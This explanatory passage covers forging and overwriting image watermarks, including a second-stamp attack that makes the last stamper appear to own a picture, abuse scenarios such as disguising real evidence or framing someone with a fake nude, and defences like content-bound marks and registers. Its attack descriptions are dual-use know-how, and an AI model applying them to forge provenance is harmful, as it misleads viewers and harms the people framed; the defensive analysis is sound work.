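Forging a watermark requires no new technique. Anyone with the encoder can mark any picture, and an attacker who has recovered a fixed pattern by averaging marked images can add it to a clean photo as easily as subtract it from a marked one. Aistov and colleagues cite two research teams that forged marks with only black-box access, one working on generated pictures and the other on marks added to finished pictures.

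The second-stamp attack can forge a new watermark and erase the old one at the same time. When Bulychev and colleagues stamped a picture that carried a different kind of watermark, the detector read 99% of the new message. When the existing watermark was of the same kind, the detector still read 99% for three of the five message-carrying schemes. The second stamp often made the first owner's message unreadable, so whoever stamped the picture last appeared to own it.

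Forged "do not edit" marks would first harm people with ordinary photos. For example, someone could copy the mark onto a rival shop's catalogue to stop the shop from retouching its own pictures. At the stricter threshold in the SynthID example, an editing service would refuse 1,000 marked portraits and about 100 other pictures a day. If pranksters put forged marks on another 20,000 ordinary photos a day, only about one refusal in 21 would protect anyone. The service would soon have a good commercial reason to turn off the check.

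Forgery also weakens watermarks as evidence. If a real photo or message screenshot showed a man abusing someone, he could add the watermark used for AI output and claim the image was fake. If portraits carried a watermark with their owner's number, an abuser could put a woman's number on a fake nude of her, making it look as if she had issued the picture herself.

One defence, which SynthID also uses, is to make each mark depend on its picture. Lee and Cho mention SEAL, a 2025 scheme that ties the mark to what a generated image shows. But an edit that changes the content may also break this link.

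Another approach is to trust a mark only together with a register. *Image Watermarking With Memory Across Reissuance* (2026) describes an issuer who marks successive authorised versions of a picture and records each one. The tests attacked 480 originals, producing about 13,000 images, assuming the attacker had the public encoder and decoder but not the issuer's key. Forging a mark does not create an entry in the register, and a picture is no longer authorised if its mark is removed.

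That second rule is safe for a mark that grants permission, because an attacker gains nothing by removing it. Removing a "do not edit" mark, however, makes the picture editable. An editing service could instead alter only photos that carry a valid permission, but hardly any photos have one, so the service would have to turn away nearly all its customers.

A register can at least show whose claim came first, which two watermarks on one picture cannot reliably do. A dated entry made when the employer published the portrait would show that the woman's claim came before the stranger's.
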